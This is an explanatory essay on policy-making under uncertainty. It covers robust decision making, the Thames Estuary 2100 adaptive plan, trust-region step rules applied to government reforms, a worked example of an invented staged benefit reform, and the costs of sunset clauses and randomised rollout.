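Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making, which starts from a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts run the plan through a policy model thousands of times, varying assumptions such as population, prices and rainfall. They look for combinations that make the plan fail, change the plan to deal with them and run it again. Officials then see what the improved plan costs and which conditions would still make it fail. Paz similarly thinks simulation is more useful for exposing unintended consequences than for prediction.

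Suppose a seaside town can build a low wall, a high wall, or a low wall with foundations wide enough to raise it later. The table gives the total cost of building and flood damage, in millions of pounds. Regret is how much more a choice costs than the cheapest choice in the same future.

| | Sea rises slowly | Moderately | Quickly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 20 | 60 | 150 | 70 |
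| High wall | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Low wall that the town can raise | 30 | 75 | 95 | 15 |

The extendable wall is never the cheapest, but it always comes close. An analyst who puts the chances of the three futures at 60%, 30% and 10% would still choose the ordinary low wall, which costs 45 on average, compared with 50 for the extendable one. If the chance of a moderate rise stays at 30%, the extendable wall becomes cheaper on average once the chance of a fast rise passes about 18%. Nobody can reliably tell a 10% chance from an 18% chance for an event decades away, which is the main reason to look at regret.

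AI makes it easy to do many runs, and a language model can suggest futures that the staff hadn't considered. But every run shares the policy model's omissions. If a model of price reform leaves out hoarding, hoarding won't appear in any of ten thousand runs. The choice of futures matters too, since one far-fetched disaster on the list can lead the town to pay for a wall it will never need.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

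The extendable wall is useful only if the town decides to raise it in time. Adaptive pathways build that later decision into the plan. Planners choose what to do now, list what they could do next and name the signals that would make them switch. The signal must arrive early enough for the next measure to be ready:

latest decision date = date the present measure stops being good enough − time needed to replace it

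London's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, is the best-known example. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the plan benefits 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates at Woolwich, closes when forecasters expect water to flow over the walls upstream. The plan assumes the barrier will give enough protection until 2070.

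The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for upgrading or replacing the barrier. The agency could upgrade it, with or without flood storage on four marshes downstream. It could build a new barrier at either of two downstream sites, with one set of gates or with two sets and locks for ships. Or it could add locks and a second set of gates to the existing barrier. Current sea level projections don't justify the cost of a second set of gates, but the agency expects London to need one by 2120 whichever option it picks first.

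The Thames Estuary 2100 plan fixes the height that each defence must reach but allows the date of the work to change. If the sea rises faster than expected, the Environment Agency brings the work forward without redesigning it. Staff check indicators such as population, the condition of the defences and the rate of sea-level rise every five years, and update the whole plan every ten. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes what the first full update changed.

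| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Deadline for raising defences downstream | 2040 | 2040 |
| Deadline for choosing the barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
| Options still open | All, with two favourites | All, with costs and benefits now closer |
| Time allowed for planning downstream work | 5 years | 10–15 years |
| Expected loss of intertidal habitat by 2105 | 1,200 hectares | 598 hectares |

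The Environment Agency revised the plan and corrected its own error about habitat. The reviews have also been on schedule. The agency reported on the indicators in *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) and again in 2021, and it added a summary of the 15-year review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* page in August 2026.

Keeping the options open costs money because the agency needs rights to land for all of them until it chooses one, and demand for land in the estuary is very high. A developer who would have built on one of those sites cannot use it, even though the barrier may be built elsewhere.

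### Whether a signal leads to action

The most important signal to monitor is how often the barrier closes. Brand and Haigh, whose projection tool simulates future closures, put the limit at an average of 50 a year, because staff need the remaining time for maintenance. The average matters because closures vary widely from year to year. According to *Before the flood*, a newspaper feature reposted on e-mc2.gr, the barrier closed 74 times in the 2010s, 50 of them in the winter of 2013–14. An agency that reacted to that winter would have acted too soon, though waiting for a ten-year average may delay action too long.

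In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior officials now expect London to need a replacement barrier between 2050 and 2060. The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing that report, adds that closures may reach 50 a year by 2035 and that a new barrier could take as long as 30 years to build. If building takes 30 years, a barrier needed by 2070 requires a decision by 2040, as the plan says. A barrier needed by 2060 requires a decision by 2030, and one needed by 2050 would have required a decision by 2020.

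The closures raise a similar problem. Higher walls upstream would let the agency close the gates less often, but the deadline for raising them is 15 years after closures may reach the limit. The agency can narrow the gap by improving its forecasts and by no longer closing the barrier for smaller river floods. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that some people inside the agency doubt the upstream work is feasible, because so many landowners have to take part. The agency owns 12% of the estuary's flood defences.

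Critics of plans like this often object that governments ignore signals once acting on them becomes expensive. The Thames plan hasn't yet disproved this, because its revisions have moved dates and corrected figures, which costs little. A new barrier may cost at least £20 billion, up from earlier public estimates of £6–9 billion, and Rosanes notes that nobody has settled how to pay for it. The agency told the Financial Times that it is assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier.

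American health policy is a clearer case of a government ignoring its own trigger. A 1997 law cut doctors' fees under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, whenever spending grew faster than a target. Congress allowed one cut in 2002, then overrode the formula 17 times and abolished it in 2015. The trigger worked every time, but doctors and their patients stood to lose a great deal at once. London's planners have one advantage over Congress, which is that hardly anyone benefits from flooding.

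### The trust-region rule

Numerical optimisation, the mathematics of searching for the best value of a function, has a rule for deciding how far to trust a model. The computer builds a simple model that should be accurate near its present position. It takes the step that the model rates best within a set distance, called the radius, and then calculates

ratio = actual improvement / predicted improvement

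In *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025), the computer doubles the radius if the ratio is above 0.75 and the last step used the full radius. It cuts the radius to a quarter of its size if the ratio is below 0.25, and leaves it unchanged if the ratio is in between. If the step achieved almost nothing or made things worse, the computer also undoes the step. *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I* (2026) explains that a poor ratio usually means the region was too large for the model, which should do better in a smaller one.

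A government could treat its policy model the same way. If the model predicts a gain of 2 points from a small change and the actual gain is 1.8, the ratio of actual to predicted gain is 0.9, and the next change can be twice as large. Callander's voters could take a large first step because they knew how uncertain its results were. The trust-region rule suits a government that has to find out how good its model is.

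A good rule can't make up for a bad model, however. Rieussec and Bastin (2026), in *A numerical study of radius update rules in trust-region algorithms*, combined various radius rules with four models that estimate the function's curvature in different ways. The choice of model accounted for 96.5% of the variation in results and the choice of rule for 1.6%. Because the model sets the direction of each step and the rule sets only its length, a ministry with a good rule but a wrong model of the labour market will take shorter steps that still go in the wrong direction.

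### What breaks when the steps are policies

Noise makes the ratio unreliable when steps are small. Suppose a ministry measures employment before and after a change, and each measurement can be off by 1 point. If the change really does bring the predicted half a point, the measured gain could be anything from −1.5 to 2.5, and the ratio anything from −3 to 5. Sun and Nocedal (2022), in *A Trust Region Method for the Optimization of Noisy Functions*, deal with this by adding an allowance for noise to both halves of the fraction:

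ratio = (actual improvement + rε) / (predicted improvement + rε)

Here ε is the largest possible error in one measurement, and r is 4 if the computer enlarges its steps whenever the ratio passes 0.5. In the example, the ratio now stays between 0.56 and 1.44, so the ministry would always take a larger step next time. Larger steps make sense for a computer, because the effect of a step must be big enough to detect above the noise. But the adjusted rule can also accept steps that make things worse, and a ministry would do better to reduce the noise by measuring more people than to make larger changes to their lives.

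A second difficulty is delay. A computer gets the ratio almost at once, but a ministry may wait two years for one, and by then the economy may have changed since the model proved reliable.

The most serious difficulty is that a government, unlike a computer, may be unable to undo a bad step. The rule bases the size of the next step only on how accurate the last prediction was, not on how much harm the step could do. Four good results in a row make the step 16 times as large, which could raise a fishing quota past the point where the stock collapses. A government therefore needs a separate limit based on what it could undo, however accurate the model has been.

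Officials can also game the ratio by predicting very little. A ministry that forecasts a 1-point gain in employment and gets it has a perfect ratio, even if the policy costs more than that gain is worth.

### A benefit reform from forecast to expiry

An invented reform shows how these methods fit together. A country has 30 regions, each with 15,000 new jobseekers a year, half of whom are in work twelve months later. An AI model searches 2,000 designs for unemployment benefit and recommends letting people keep part of their benefit for six months after they start a job. The best of many forecasts tends to be too optimistic, so the ministry corrects for this and expects the share in work at twelve months to rise by 4 percentage points.

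The new benefit costs an extra £300 per jobseeker, and the ministry values each additional person in work at £12,000. The reform therefore breaks even if it raises the share of jobseekers in work by 2.5 percentage points (300/12,000). It gains £180 per jobseeker if the increase is 4 points and loses £180 if the increase is 1 point.

Before the launch, the ministry publishes its forecast, the break-even figure and two rival forecasts. A university's model predicts 2 points, and the average of past trials suggests 1.5. The law sets aside £25 million to pay people what they were promised and move them back to the old benefit if the policy is reversed. The law also expires after five years unless parliament renews it.

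| When | What the ministry learns | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The three forecasts disagree, and only one is above break-even | Start in six regions chosen at random |
| Month 6 | Fewer than 1% of payments are late, the limit it set for suspending the scheme | Continue |
| End of year 2 | Employment rose by 1 point, not 4 | Don't extend it, and test a cheaper version |
| End of year 4 | The cheaper version raised employment by 0.4 points, against a forecast of 2 | Stop |
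| End of year 5 | The law expires | Pay what it still owes from the reversal budget |

The result at the end of year 2 gives a ratio of exactly 0.25, which is on the boundary, so the textbook rule would leave the step unchanged. The measurement is also uncertain. If regional employment normally varies by about 1.5 points, comparing six regions with the other 24 gives a 95% range of roughly −0.4 to 2.4 points. That range includes zero, so the ministry can't tell whether the benefit helped at all. But the whole range is below 2.5 points, so the ministry can conclude that the benefit isn't worth the money as designed.

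The minister could still argue that the scheme needs more time, but the published break-even figure and the expiry date make that harder. To extend the scheme past that date, someone would have to persuade parliament to vote for a benefit that has missed its forecast.

Interviews suggest the result was poor because many caseworkers mentioned the payment only after people had found jobs, when it could no longer affect their search. In the second test, caseworkers explain the payment at the first meeting. It lasts three months instead of six, which halves the cost and lowers the break-even point to 1.25 points. This time the ministry randomly assigns people within the six regions, with 45,000 in each group. That narrows the range to between −0.3 and 1.1 points, which is again entirely below break-even. Participants may also have taken jobs from people in the other group, so even the estimate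 of 0.4 points is probably too high. The ratio is 0.2, and there is no remaining reason to try another version.

If the model had been right, staging would have cost about £130 million, because 720,000 jobseekers in the other regions would have missed a benefit worth £180 each over the two years of the first trial. If the true effect is 1 point, the trial loses about £32 million. A national launch would have no comparison group, so it might take five years to judge and lose £405 million. Leaving aside the cost of reversal, staging is the better choice if the chance of failure is above about 26%. The ministry had good reason to think it was, since two of the three forecasts were below break-even.

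### What each safeguard costs

A sunset clause works only if the legislature is willing to let the law lapse. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired on schedule in 2004. The tax cuts of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2010, but Congress extended them and then made most of them permanent, since letting them lapse would have raised taxes on millions of voters. Sunset clauses also take up legislators' time. If a parliament passes 50 acts a year, each with a five-year life, and renews them all, it will face 100 renewals a year by the eleventh year. AI could prepare the evidence for each one, but members might still approve them in bulk. A good law can also lapse because its opponents block its renewal to win concessions on something else.

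Randomised rollout treats similar people differently. In the invented reform, a jobseeker's benefit depends on a lottery between regions. A lottery is easier to defend when nobody knows whether the policy helps, or when there isn't enough money to include everyone at first. It becomes harder to defend once early results look good. Finland accepted a lottery when it gave 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people a basic income of €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. Participants worked slightly more than the comparison group in the second year. But the government had tightened the rules for ordinary unemployment benefit in January 2018, which affected the comparison group more, so researchers couldn't fully separate the effects of the two reforms. A government that wants to learn from a trial has to leave related policies alone for a while, so ministers who want to change those policies have to wait.

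Politicians have their own reasons to avoid staging. *Policy changes should be rolled out gradually*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for random staging by default, but a comment beneath it concedes that elections make this difficult. A minister may leave office before the results arrive, and the next government can more easily cancel a policy that covers only part of the country. Ministers therefore have an incentive to make their policies hard to reverse.

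Rival models help only if they can make different mistakes. Three language models trained on similar text may share a mistake, so the ministry in the example also used a plain average of past trials, which came closest to the result. Independent forecasts cost money and take time, but if the ministry publishes all of them before the launch, everyone can see afterwards which was most accurate.

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, would set conditions before a simulated population influences a decision at all. They propose three:

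- Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. Historical data on these groups partly reflect past discrimination, and a flawed result in an official record can become the baseline for later models.
- The people whom a model simulates should help choose the scenarios and outcomes, and be able to contest the results.
- Someone identifiable should answer for each important choice, and whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation.

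They also want developers to publish reports on how they built and tested a simulation and how governments have used it. They worry partly about misuse, since a simulation that helps a government design services for immigrants could also help it find the most effective way to deport them.

The second condition could have improved the invented benefit. Two years before the interviews, jobseekers would probably have told the ministry that nobody had mentioned the payment to them. But Luo and colleagues go further and count any divergence between a model and a community's own reports as a failure of the model. People can be wrong about what would help them, and those who come to meetings may not be typical. Luo and colleagues also advise leaving out groups for which nobody can validate a simulation, but a ministry might then design its policy around the people it can simulate. It is too strong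 to claim, as they do, that ordinary tests of accuracy don't work because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. A randomised rollout gives a good estimate of that for the average participant, though not for each small group.

### Reforms that cannot be staged

The LessWrong post also rates ten British acts of 2026 by how easily the government could have introduced them in randomly chosen places. Three would have worked well, including acts on schools and policing, where local bodies already run the service. Five would have been awkward, such as restrictions on tobacco, which fail if smokers can drive to the next county. The post rates one act, on pension schemes, as impossible to introduce this way, and the last only paid for a memorial. These are one person's quick ratings, but they suggest that governments could introduce acts this way more often than they try to.

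Some reforms, such as a new currency or a change in which side of the road people drive on, have to cover everyone at once because their value comes from everyone doing the same thing. Others can't be confined to a trial area, because a new species released in one region can spread to others, and a model's weights published in one region are available everywhere. An emergency may leave no time for a trial, though a government can still set an end date for the policy, as Britain did with its pandemic wage scheme. And raising an official price in stages causes hoarding if people know it will keep rising.

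In such cases a government has to gather evidence beforehand, from other countries and from testing the plan against many possible futures, and spend more on keeping the reform reversible. It may also be able to phase in a reform by something other than place, such as date of birth. Governments often raise the pension age this way, which lets researchers compare people born just before and just after the cut-off. Within a few years they can see whether the later-born group works longer, though any effect on poverty in old age will still take decades to appear.
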